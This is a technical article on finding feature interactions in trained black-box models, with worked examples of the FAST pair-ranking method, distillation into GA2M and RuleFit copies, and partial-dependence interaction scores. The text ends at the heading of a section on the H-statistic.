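# Detecting feature interactions in black-box models: pairwise ranking with FAST and rule extraction with RuleFit

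## What a feature interaction is and where to look for one

A feature is one column of the data from which a model predicts, such as a car's age or brand. Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. In French motor insurance records, for example, new cars of the brand coded B12 have 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, trained a model on these records, and it predicted a claim rate for new B12 cars 2.3 times what the separate effects of vehicle age and brand would give. An insurer with one surcharge for age and another for brand would therefore undercharge owners of new B12 cars.

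The study of feature interactions is older than machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to the nineteenth century, when John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran factorial experiments at the Rothamsted agricultural station, observing every combination of the treatments under study. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs yield information about interactions, and his analysis of variance provided a way to test for them. These experimenters chose a few factors in advance. Analysts today more often start with a model already trained on dozens of features, typically a large collection of decision trees or a neural network. If they can examine the model only through its inputs and predictions, it is a black-box model. Two well-known methods for finding interactions are FAST (2013), which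 ranks every pair of features, and RuleFit (2008), which turns decision trees into a weighted list of if-then rules.

### Additivity and order

A function is additive in two features when it equals a constant plus a separate function of each feature. An interaction is any departure from that form. Gao and Sun illustrate this with a small table for features x₁ and x₂. Each cell gives a model's mean prediction when x₁ and x₂ are set to the values shown and the other features keep their values in the data. This mean is called the pair's partial dependence.

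| x₁ | Additive: x₂ = 0 | Additive: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ | Interacting: x₂ = 0 | Interacting: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

The additive half starts from 100. Moving x₁ to 2 or 3 subtracts 10 or 30, and moving x₂ to 1 adds 20, which reproduces all six cells. The effect of x₁ is not a straight line, but additivity doesn't require one. In the interacting half, one cell has changed from 90 to 130, so x₂ now adds 60 in the bottom row. A constant plus a separate effect for each feature cannot produce that table, because x₂ would have to add the same amount in every row. The interaction belongs to the pair of features, not to the changed cell, because either raising the 70 to 110 or lowering the 130 to 90 would restore additivity.

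When a model has more than two features, the definition of an interaction has to account for the others. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), which introduced RuleFit, defines two features xⱼ and xₖ as not interacting if the prediction F(x) equals the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on xⱼ and one that does not depend on xₖ. Both functions can depend on the remaining features in any way.

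A formula's appearance is a poor guide to whether it passes this test. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, where FAST first appeared, consider

F(x) = log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃.

Here x₁ and x₃ are multiplied, but the logarithm turns their product into the sum 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so they do not interact. The only interaction is between x₂ and x₃. Tsang and colleagues give the opposite example, sin(x₁ + x₂), where the features are added but still interact, because the effect of raising x₁ depends on the value of x₂.

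For smooth functions, an equivalent test is whether the mixed second derivative with respect to the two features is nonzero anywhere. This test fails on decision trees, whose predictions are flat between jumps, and on piecewise-linear neural networks. For those models, analysts compare finite differences, like the 20 and the 60 in the table.

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. Tsang and colleagues define a set of features as interacting when F cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. The product x₁x₂x₃, for example, is an interaction of order three. An interaction of any order implies an interaction in every smaller group of its features, so the three pairs inside x₁x₂x₃ also interact, although perhaps too weakly for a search over pairs to detect. Most searches stop at pairs because the number of candidates grows quickly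 with order. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

Joint interactions involve three or more features. Localised interactions hold only in a small region of the data, such as one age group. In geographic interactions, the effect of a feature depends on location.

### The scale of the prediction

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the prediction. In the additive half of the table, x₂ adds 20 in every row, so there is no interaction on the original scale, but it multiplies the prediction by 1.20, 1.22 and 1.29, which is an interaction on a logarithmic scale. Both descriptions are correct. Insurers commonly multiply rating factors together, which makes the tariff additive in logarithms, so Gao and Sun test the French insurance pairs on the log of the claim rate.

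The problem comes up most often with models of yes-or-no outcomes. These models usually add their terms in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) of an event with probability p. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) proves that in an additive logistic model, moving a feature from one value to another changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other features are. The change in probability, however, can depend on the other features. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) gives the example of a feature that multiplies the odds by five. It raises a 10% risk to about 36%, an increase of 0.257. If another feature also multiplies the odds by five, a person who already has that feature starts at 36%, and the original feature raises their risk to 74%, an increase of 0.378. The model therefore has an interaction in probability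 even though it has none in log-odds.

For this reason, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) gives separate conditions of no interaction for differences in probability, for log-risk and for log-odds. If x₂ raises the prediction at one value of x₁ and lowers it at another, the interaction is present on all of these scales, because no increasing transformation can make the two effects equal. If the effect changes only in size, the interaction may be present on one scale and absent on another, so a report of it should name the scale. The natural choice is the scale on which the model adds its terms, which is log-odds for a classifier and log-rate for a count model.

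### Tools

A decision tree sorts rows of data using yes-or-no tests on one feature at a time, such as whether a driver is under 36, and predicts the same value for all rows that reach the same end point. When a path includes tests on two features, the effect of one can depend on the value of the other. Trees can therefore represent interactions that nobody specified.

Boosting builds a model from hundreds or thousands of small trees in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and boosting adds only a fraction of that tree's prediction to the model. *Improved prediction rule ensembling through model-based data generation* (Markovitch and Fokkema, 2021) uses 500 trees, each at most three questions deep, and adds one hundredth of each tree's prediction. XGBoost is a widely used boosting program.

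An additive model sums one function per feature:

g(E[y]) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, and the link function g sets the scale, such as log-odds. The model contains no interactions, and a reader can plot each function as a curve. Lou and colleagues add a small number of two-feature terms, which a reader can view as heat maps, and call the result a GA2M. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), its common implementation, builds the functions by boosting.

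A row's residual is its target minus the additive model's prediction. Because that model has already fitted each feature's individual effect, the residuals contain the interactions, along with noise and any error in the additive fit.

Lasso regression fits a weighted sum of many terms by minimising the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. A large λ sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of terms. Analysts usually choose λ by checking predictions on rows held out of the fit.

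Average precision scores a ranked list of pairs against the pairs known to interact, called the true pairs. For each true pair, one computes the share of pairs down to its rank that are true, and then averages these shares. If the three true pairs in a list are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1. Because the true pairs must be known, researchers mostly use average precision on simulated data.

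### Three things a claim can be about

A claim that x₁ and x₂ interact can be about the process that generated the data, one trained model, or what a learning algorithm consistently learns when retrained on fresh data.

The data-generating process is the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) writes as a function F(X) plus irreducible error. Outside simulations, F is generally unknown, but a trained model is a specific function that anyone with access can query. Gao and Sun define their target through the learning algorithm, counting an interaction as real if a second run on separate rows reproduces it and the repeated pattern is large enough to be of practical interest.

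Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the answers can differ even for single features. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in a US health survey of 25,535 people and left out body mass index. An importance method that changes the model's inputs and observes its output gives body mass index a score of zero. A method that follows the correlations in the data gives it some credit, because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the question. A person refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist searching for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in any particular model.

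Interactions can likewise be present in a trained model but absent from the process that generated its data. Gao and Sun simulated data with one true interaction, x₀x₁, and added noisy copies of both features, x₂ of x₀ and x₃ of x₁, each with a correlation of 0.9 to its original. With XGBoost as the learning algorithm, their method returned the true pair and two proxy pairs, which contain a copy in place of an original, in 19 of 20 runs. The data-generating formula has no proxy terms, but the trained model used the copies to represent part of the interaction. The proxies also hold for the algorithm, because a model trained on separate rows reproduced them at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. With a neural network instead of XGBoost, the method returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Showing that an algorithm learns an interaction again on new data therefore supports a claim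 about that algorithm only.

In the French insurance data, vehicle age and region had the fifth strongest interaction of 36 pairs in a model trained on one part of the policies. A model trained by the same algorithm on another part reproduced 3% of the pattern. Each model had learned its own regional corrections for new cars, from a few hundred to a few thousand such cars per region, and the corrections did not match. The interaction is present in the first model, but the algorithm does not reliably learn it. Nobody knows the true claim process, but the second model's version of the pattern never significantly improved predictions on held-out policies, which is evidence against an interaction in that process too.

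An interaction can also be strong in the data and weak in the model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted two transparent models of the same type to loans from the online lender Lending Club, one to predict the company's risk scores and one to predict actual defaults. A home mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later loans. This interaction was much larger in the model of defaults than in the model of scores, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the company was slow to update its scoring.

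### Applying FAST and RuleFit to a trained model

Analysts normally fit FAST and RuleFit to labelled data, meaning rows with recorded outcomes. Lou and colleagues fit an additive model to the outcomes and search its residuals for interacting pairs. Friedman and Popescu choose the rule weights that best predict the outcomes. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) also use both methods as baselines on labelled datasets in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. The results are estimates about the data-generating process, so the top pairs from running FAST on the labels don't show which interactions a particular black-box model has learned.

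Distillation closes the gap by training a simple model on the predictions of a complex one. The steps are as follows.

1. Collect rows of data, real ones where possible, and obtain the black box's prediction for each.
2. Express the predictions on the scale of interest, for instance log-odds for a classifier.
3. Put these numbers in place of the labels and fit FAST with its GA2M, or RuleFit, as one would to any numeric outcome.
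4. On rows held out of the fit, measure how closely the copy's predictions match those of the black box.
5. If the match is close, read the interactions from the copy.

*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) cites evidence that training on predicted labels instead of true ones, as in step 3, can substantially improve fidelity, which is how closely the new model matches the original. Predictions also carry no random noise if the model returns the same answer for the same row, as a fixed model usually does. The residuals of an additive copy then consist of interactions and the copy's own shortcomings.

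In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data from a function without interactions. An additive copy reproduced the network with a root-mean-square error of 0.08. When they added three interaction terms to the function, the additive copy's error rose to 0.35. The curves for single features can also absorb part of each interaction. Some curves changed shape when the interaction terms were added, but the curve for x₂ did not, because its interaction x₁x₂ averages to zero over x₁. An unremarkable curve is therefore not evidence that a feature acts alone.

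In a bicycle-rental example, an additive copy of a network predicted rentals with an error of 0.98. Adding pair terms reduced the error to 0.60, while the network's own error was 0.38. One important pair was the time of day and whether the day was a working day. Demand peaked at commuting hours on working days and around midday at weekends.

The rows in step 1 need to be chosen carefully. Markovitch and Fokkema generate 10,000 rows for a RuleFit-type model by resampling each feature independently, then label them with the boosted trees. The large sample should make the lasso more stable, but independent resampling destroys the correlations between features, so the black box is used to predict on combinations that may never occur. Markovitch and Fokkema also expect the RuleFit-type model to inherit the black box's reliance on irrelevant features. This is a drawback for learning about the data-generating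 process, but someone auditing the black box would want to see that reliance.

For step 4, analysts use root-mean-square error or R² for numeric predictions and the rate of agreement for classes. Agreement can make a copy look better than it is when one class is rare, as *DeforestVis* (2023) notes. It helps to compare the copy with a more flexible one fitted to the same predictions. In the 2017 audits by Tan and colleagues, a GA2M copy of a Chicago police risk score had an error of 16.5 on a scale of 0 to 500, while a random forest, which averages many large trees, had an error of 14.0. The gap suggests that the score contains structure beyond single features and pairs.

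Their audit of COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending, went worse. On a scale of 1 to 10, the additive copy had an error of 2.01, the copy with pair terms 2.00 and the random forest 2.02. Every copy was off by about two points, and a statistical test indicated that the public data lacked features COMPAS relies on, so the tiny gain from pair terms is not evidence that COMPAS uses no interactions. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data only brought the error down to 1.98. When a copy matches the black box this poorly, neither the interactions it contains nor those it lacks support conclusions about the black box. Its terms still describe the copy, but that is of little use to an auditor.

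*Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation* (2019) adds that the black box itself should predict accurately, since otherwise the interpretation may be irrelevant. This condition holds for a researcher using the model to learn about the world, but an auditor has good reason to study the interactions of an inaccurate model that is already in use.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that a copy can match the black box's predictions without reaching them in the same way. When features are correlated, the copy can attribute an interaction to a closely related pair and still predict almost perfectly. The remedy is to test the pairs it suggests on the black box itself, by setting the two features to chosen values and checking whether the effect of one changes with the value of the other.

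## Ranking every pair of features with FAST

To find the interacting pairs among 50 features, an analyst could fit a two-feature function to each of the 1,225 pairs and see which functions improve the predictions. Lou and colleagues judged that this takes too much computation for large datasets. Their method, FAST, fits each pair with a simpler model that makes only four different predictions, and ranks the pairs by how much that model reduces the error. Only pairs near the top of the ranking then get a full two-feature function.

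*FAST* (Liu and Mazumder, 2024) presents a different method with the same name, an optimisation procedure that fits additive models about a hundred times faster than the EBM software does. It does not rank pairs of features.

### The procedure

For any numeric target, FAST proceeds in seven steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the target. Lou and colleagues boost small trees that each split on a single feature, and stop when further cuts on single features no longer reduce the error.
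2. Subtract the model's predictions from the target to get the residuals.
3. Divide each feature into b bins with roughly equal numbers of rows.
4. For one pair, place one cut on each feature at a boundary between bins. The two cuts sort the rows into four quadrants.
5. Predict the mean residual in each quadrant, and record how much this reduces the sum of squared residuals.
6. Try every combination of cuts. The largest reduction is the pair's score.
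7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every pair, and sort the pairs by score.

The additive model must be fitted first because four quadrants can also capture main effects. Suppose the target is +2 when x₁ is high and −2 when it is low, whatever the value of x₂. On the raw target, a cut in the middle of x₁ removes all the squared error, so x₁ would seem to interact with x₂ and every other feature. An additive model fits this target exactly, so every residual and score is zero. If the additive model fits badly, part of a main effect stays in the residuals and inflates the scores of all pairs that contain that feature.

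### The arithmetic of a score

Take a quadrant with n rows whose residuals R sum to S. The four-quadrant model predicts the mean, S/n, for each of these rows. The squared error in the quadrant becomes

Σ(R − S/n)² = ΣR² − 2(S/n)S + n(S/n)² = ΣR² − S²/n.

The error therefore falls by S²/n, and the total reduction for the pair is the sum over the four quadrants:

reduction = S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂ + S₃²/n₃ + S₄²/n₄.

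Each quadrant adds its number of rows times its squared mean residual to the pair's score. Scores therefore grow with dataset size, so an analyst can compare them only within one run.

Suppose 160 rows fall evenly into the four quadrants of a 2-by-2 checkerboard. The residual is +2 when both features are low or both are high, and −2 otherwise, so the squared residuals add up to 160 × 4 = 640. If each feature is cut in the middle, each quadrant has 40 rows whose residuals sum to +80 or −80, and it contributes 6,400/40 = 160 to the reduction in squared error. The four quadrants together reduce the squared error by 640, which is all of it.

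Now spread the same 160 rows over a 4-by-4 checkerboard, with ten rows in each cell:

| | x₂ bin 1 | x₂ bin 2 | x₂ bin 3 | x₂ bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ bin 1 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| x₁ bin 2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| x₁ bin 3 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| x₁ bin 4 | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Every row and column of the table averages zero, so an additive model can explain none of this pattern and the whole 640 belongs to the interaction. Yet a cut through the middle of either feature leaves equal numbers of positive and negative cells in every quadrant, and the reduction is zero. The best cuts separate one corner cell from the rest. With the top-left corner, the quadrants are:

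- the corner cell, with 10 rows and a sum of +20, which contributes 40;
- the rest of its row, with 30 rows and a sum of −20, which contributes 13.3;
- the rest of its column, with the same figures, which contributes 13.3;
- the other nine cells, with 90 rows and a sum of +20, which contribute 4.4.

The total is 71.1 out of 640, or 11%. A 2-by-2 checkerboard with residuals of only ±0.67 would get the same score, even though its effect on each prediction is a third as large. FAST can therefore rank a strong but finely patterned interaction below weaker ones with a simpler shape.

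Many real interactions lie between these extremes. For the product x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, the best cuts are at zero. The mean in each quadrant is +1/4 or −1/4, and these four means explain 9/16 (about 56%) of the variance.

### How cumulative tables make the search cheap

With 8 bins per feature, there are 7 × 7 = 49 ways to place the two cuts. FAST goes through the rows once for each pair of features, rather than once for each placement, and fills two 8 × 8 tables, one with the sum of residuals in each cell and one with the number of rows.

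It then builds a running total. Let A(p, q) be the sum of residuals for rows in the first p bins of x₁ and the first q bins of x₂. Each entry comes from the one above it:

A(p, q) = A(p − 1, q) + the first q cells of row p.

This gives the residual sum A of the low–low quadrant for every pair of cuts. If U is the sum of residuals over the first p bins of x₁, V is the sum over the first q bins of x₂, and T is the sum over all rows, the other three quadrants have sums U − A, V − A and T − U − V + A. The same subtractions on row counts give the count in each quadrant. Scoring one pair of cuts therefore takes a small, fixed number of operations, regardless of the number of rows.

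In the 4-by-4 example, A(1, 1) is 20, and U, V and T are all zero, which gives the sums −20, −20 and +20 used above. This is no accident. When an additive model has fitted the mean of every bin, U, V and T are zero for every pair, and the score for a cut reduces to

A² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄).

Each cut then tests only the surplus in one quadrant, because the surpluses in the other three have the same size, with alternating signs. A pattern that changes sign several times across a feature's range leaves little surplus in any quadrant.

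The number of steps per pair is proportional to N + b², where N is the number of rows and b is the number of bins per feature. For 10,000 rows and 8 bins, that is 10,064 steps, compared with 490,000 for a program that rereads the rows for each of the 49 cuts. Ranking all 1,225 pairs of 50 features takes about 12 million steps. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of features, and Lou and colleagues aim only at problems with up to thousands of features.

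### From the ranking to a GA2M

Ideally, an analyst would add the best pair to the additive model, refit the whole model, rank the remaining pairs on the new residuals, and repeat until accuracy stopped improving. Lou and colleagues describe this procedure, but for large datasets they build the GA2M in two stages to avoid a full refit for every added pair.

The first stage fits the best additive model. The second stage freezes that model's single-feature functions, takes the top K pairs from one run of FAST, and fits a function for each pair to the residuals. The choice of K depends on the available computing power.

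Boosting builds the pair functions from trees with a special shape. An ordinary tree chooses its first cut by looking at one feature alone, but after stage one no single-feature cut reduces the error, so that choice would be random. Lou and colleagues instead search for three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate cut on the second feature on each side of it. They also try the features in swapped roles and keep the better tree. One such tree is crude, but boosting adds many with different cuts, and their sum can reproduce even a 4-by-4 checkerboard. FAST's low score for a checkerboard pair is therefore a problem only if it keeps the pair out of the top K.

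Once the model is complete, Lou and colleagues rank its terms again by the standard deviation of each function over the data. This ranking can differ a good deal from the FAST ranking, and it describes the finished model better because it uses the full functions instead of four-value approximations.

### FAST in current software

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the EBM in an open-source package from Microsoft, which runs FAST automatically between the two stages. Researchers still rely on FAST. For example, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses it to choose the pair terms of its EBMs.

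The default number of pairs has changed several times, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. Until January 2021, an EBM contained no pairs unless the user asked for them. A release that month raised the default to 10, and another in June 2025 raised it again. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page now lists the default as three times the number of features for classification and five times for regression, which for 50 features means 150 or 250 of the 1,225 pairs. A copy of InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* reference page still lists an older default of 0.9 times the number of features, which would give 45.

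The current defaults allow three pairs per feature for classifiers and five for regression models. A classifier with up to seven features (21 pairs) or a regression model with up to eleven (55 pairs) can therefore include every pair, which leaves FAST nothing to select. The presence of a pair in a default EBM is no evidence that its features interact. InterpretML advises users to include more pairs than they want and then drop the less important ones. It also reports that regression models predict best with 25 to 50 pairs per feature, which is too many to inspect.

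The software differs from the 2013 method in two other ways. For pairs, it now uses 64 bins per feature by default, a number chosen for predictive accuracy and fitting time, whereas Lou and colleagues used 8 in their rankings. Since a February 2024 release, it also uses the second derivatives of the loss, known as Hessians, to rank pairs. This change matters mainly for yes-or-no outcomes. For a row with outcome y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, the residual is y − p and the second derivative is p(1 − p). The score formula uses the sum of the second derivatives instead of the number of rows, so a row with a prediction of 50% has a weight of 0.25 and a row with a prediction of 1% has a weight of about 0.01.

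Analysts can also rank pairs without building an EBM by calling InterpretML's *measure_interactions*, which takes the data and a target and returns the ranked pairs with their strengths. It uses 32 bins by default and requires at least two rows on each side of a cut. It also accepts an optional starting score, which can be a fitted model. Passing in the raw target without a main-effects model skips steps 1 and 2 of the procedure, so strong main effects can look like interactions. To audit a black box, the analyst would pass its predictions as the target and an additive model fitted to those predictions as the starting score.

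### The 2013 experiments

Lou and colleagues first tested how the number of bins affects FAST's average precision on random functions with known interactions. They varied the bins from 2 to 256 and the rows from 100 to a million, with 100 trials at each setting. One set of functions had 10 features and 25 random terms, and a harder set had 100 features and 1,000 terms. Average precision was highest at about 8 bins and fell slightly on either side. FAST misses some kinds of interaction when there are fewer bins and has more chances to fit noise when there are more.

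The number of rows mattered much more. With 10 features and a million rows, FAST usually ranked every true pair above every false one, for an average precision of 1. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, it needed a million rows to exceed 0.7, and it did poorly whenever there were fewer rows than pairs. These functions are demanding because each has many overlapping terms, a fair number of which involve three or more features. Still, FAST alone is unlikely to give a reliable ranking with 100 features and 5,000 rows.

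The next test compared FAST with other methods on 10,000 rows from a single function:

F(x) = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇.

The test function has eleven interacting pairs: three among x₁, x₂ and x₃, six among x₇, x₈, x₉ and x₁₀, and the pairs (x₃, x₅) and (x₂, x₇). FAST ranked ten of them above all other pairs. It ranked the eleventh, (x₈, x₁₀), below (x₁, x₇), a pair that does not interact.

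That pair is hard to find because its interaction is weak. Both features range only from 0.6 to 1. Averaged over x₇ and x₉, their joint term in the formula is a third of 1/(x₁₀√x₈). Moving x₁₀ across its whole range changes this by 0.22 when x₈ is 1 and by 0.29 when x₈ is 0.6, a difference of 0.065. The corresponding difference for x₂ and x₇ is 1. Lou and colleagues found that the signal in the residuals was as strong for the false pair as for (x₈, x₁₀). They also note that Sorokina and colleagues, in earlier work on 5,000 rows, found x₈ too weak for any of its pairs to count as interactions.

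Two slower methods found all eleven pairs. An analysis of variance fits an additive model with all pair terms and tests each term for significance. Grove, by Sorokina and colleagues, trains a model that is not allowed to combine the two features being tested and measures how much worse it predicts than an unrestricted model. Grove took almost a week on this dataset. FAST took about 10 seconds, with less than one spent ranking the pairs and the rest fitting the additive model.

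The H-statistic and GUIDE were clearly less accurate than these three methods. GUIDE also divides a pair into quadrants, but it always cuts at the medians and counts only the signs of the residuals. On the 4-by-4 checkerboard, every quadrant would contain equal numbers of plus and minus signs. Lou and colleagues also tried counting how often two features appear on the same path in boosted trees, but high counts did not match true interactions well.

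To see whether the pairs improve predictions, Lou and colleagues fitted GA2Ms to ten real datasets, including house prices (CalHousing) and relevance scores for web search (MSLR10k). The errors in the table below are root-mean-square errors for the first five datasets and percentages of wrong classifications for the other five.

| Dataset | Rows | Pairs in GA2M | Additive model | GA2M | Random forest |
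|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 7,192 | all | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CompAct | 8,192 | all | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Pole | 15,000 | top 1,000 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| CalHousing | 20,640 | all | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| MSLR10k | 1,200,192 | top 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | top 1,000 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Gisette | 6,000 | top 1,000 | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Magic | 19,020 | all | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 |
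| Letter | 20,000 | all | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Physics | 50,000 | top 1,000 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

On average, the GA2M reduced the additive model's error by 16% for regression and 19% for classification. The random forest reduced it by 17% and 21%. Pairwise interactions therefore account for most of the random forest's gain over the additive model on these datasets, except on Letter, where the forest's error is still well below the GA2M's.

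The table is weaker evidence for FAST itself. Five of the GA2Ms contain every pair, so FAST's ranking did not affect them. On the other five datasets, Lou and colleagues compared FAST's top 1,000 pairs with 1,000 random ones. On Pole, random pairs reduced the error from 21.62 to 11.37, but Pole has at most 1,176 pairs, so a random choice of 1,000 includes most of them. On MSLR10k, random pairs did as well as FAST's, with an error of 0.73. Physics is a better test because 1,000 is about a third of its pairs. Random pairs gave almost no improvement there (28.82), while FAST's pairs reduced the error to 28.20. On Gisette, which has about 12 million pairs, pairing the features with the strongest main effects gave an error of 3.08, close to FAST's 2.91 given the variation of about half a point between runs.

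### Proposed replacements

The best-documented alternative is in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022), by Hu, Chen and colleagues at Wells Fargo. It replaces FAST's four constants with a more flexible model for each pair. The method splits a small tree on one feature and, in each end node, fits a line with several bends to the other feature. It then fits a second tree with the roles swapped and scores the pair by the better of the two.

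The method also repeats the search for up to five rounds. After fitting the top pairs, it refits the main effects, ranks all pairs again on the new residuals, and adds any that it missed. This restores much of the ideal procedure that Lou and colleagues had dropped because it took too much computation. With efficient code, a full fit on 50 features took from under a minute to a few minutes for datasets of 100,000 to 10 million rows.

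Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, tested a version called GAMI-Lin-T on simulated data. They compared it with the EBM and with GAMI-Net, a neural-network form of the GA2M. GAMI-Net also chooses its pairs with FAST, but retrains all its terms together at the end. The data had 30 features, ten of which mattered, and random noise that set a minimum mean squared error of 0.25. The results below are for 500,000 rows, with correlations of 0.5 between the features that mattered.

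| True interactions | True pairs FAST missed | GAMI-Lin-T | GAMI-Net | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 products | none | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.690 |
| 8 pairs of varied shape | 2 | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.355 |
| 4 pairs, 2 with sine waves | 2 | 0.271 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The comparison with the EBM overstates the effect of the filter. On the 45 products, FAST found every pair, but the EBM's error was still far higher because it fits main effects first and never revises them. When features are correlated, those main effects wrongly include part of each interaction. GAMI-Net is the fairer comparison. Its error matched GAMI-Lin-T's where FAST found every pair. Where FAST missed both sine interactions, GAMI-Net's error was 0.195 above the floor, compared with 0.021 for GAMI-Lin-T.

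The misses have different causes. The sine terms resemble the 4-by-4 checkerboard. In this simulation, sin(πx) goes through two and a half cycles over a feature's range of −2.5 to 2.5, and four constants cannot fit that pattern. The new filter found both pairs. In the set of eight, the two missing interactions were weak, and proxy pairs of the stronger ones outranked them. In the second round, the six strong pairs were already in the model, so their proxies had nothing left to explain and the two weak pairs rose to the top. An analyst can do something similar with FAST by passing a fitted GA2M to the ranking function as the starting model and ranking the remaining pairs again.

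When the features were uncorrelated, FAST found all eight pairs in that set, and the EBM's error was only slightly higher than GAMI-Lin-T's. On a million real home mortgages, the three methods were about equally accurate, but their lists of pairs differed. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of risky over safe loans and 0.5 for a random one, was 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T, 0.853 for the EBM and 0.850 for GAMI-Net, with a standard deviation of 0.003. FAST missed the interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score, which was among the four strongest for GAMI-Lin-T and which Hu and colleagues consider plausible on subject-matter grounds. Several of the pairs it chose instead involved an indicator of late delinquency that applied to 0.2% of the rows.

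Other recent methods avoid a separate ranking step. GRAND-SLAMIN' and *BAM* (2026) choose their pairs during training. *BAM* also restricts each pair function to an ellipse, so readers can interpret it directly from its parameters. Jia and colleagues select interactions by distilling a large pretrained model for tabular data, and this approach can also find interactions among three or more features.

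Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, go further and fit every pair. Their model, CoGA2M, represents each pair by seven terms: the plain product and six products of curves at three levels of detail. A penalty on the weights discourages unnecessary terms. For 50 features, this makes 8,575 pair terms. CoGA2M ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 datasets, so with a moderate number of features, a modeller interested only in accuracy can skip the screening. Someone who wants a short list of interactions still has to rank the fitted terms afterwards.

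## Scoring pairs from a model's predictions

FAST finds interactions by fitting new models to the data. An analyst who already has a trained model can query it instead. The analyst creates rows with chosen values for two features, records the model's predictions, and measures how much the features' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This requires no labels.

### Partial dependence and interaction energy

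Partial dependence is the mean prediction that filled the cells of the earlier additive and interacting tables. Over N rows of data, the partial dependence of a model F on features xⱼ and xₖ, at the values a and b, is

Fⱼₖ(a, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(row i with xⱼ = a and xₖ = b).

Repeating the calculation for many values of a and b gives a surface. Gao and Sun turn this surface into a score in four steps:

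1. Choose grid values for each feature. They take 12 quantiles with equal weights for a numeric feature, and every level, weighted by its frequency, for a categorical one.
2. For each cell of the grid, overwrite the two columns in 3,000 rows of data and average the model's predictions.
3. Take the row mean and the column mean away from each cell, then add the mean of the whole table.
4. Square what is left and average it over the grid. The result is the pair's interaction energy.

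Step 3 removes each feature's individual effect, so an additive surface leaves zero in every cell. The energy is therefore zero if the surface is additive on the grid and positive otherwise.

Consider again the small interacting table with predictions of 100 and 120 in the first row, 90 and 110 in the second, and 70 and 130 in the third. The row means are 110, 100 and 100, the column means are 86.7 and 120, and the overall mean is 103.3. Step 3 leaves:

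| x₁ | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 2 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 3 | −13.3 | +13.3 |

Only one cell differs, by 40, from the additive version of the table, but step 3 spreads this difference over all six cells because it compares the table with its closest additive approximation. The energy is 88.9. Its square root, 9.4, is easier to judge because it is in the units of the prediction.

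With 144 cells and 3,000 rows, each pair takes 432,000 predictions, and the 1,225 pairs of 50 features take 529 million. That takes a little over a minute at the seven million predictions per second that Gao and Sun report for one graphics processor, but it is impractical for a slow model or one behind an interface that charges by use. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) reduces the computation for a related score by first measuring how strongly each feature interacts with all the others taken together, then scoring only the 66 pairs among the top 12 features.

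### The H-statistic

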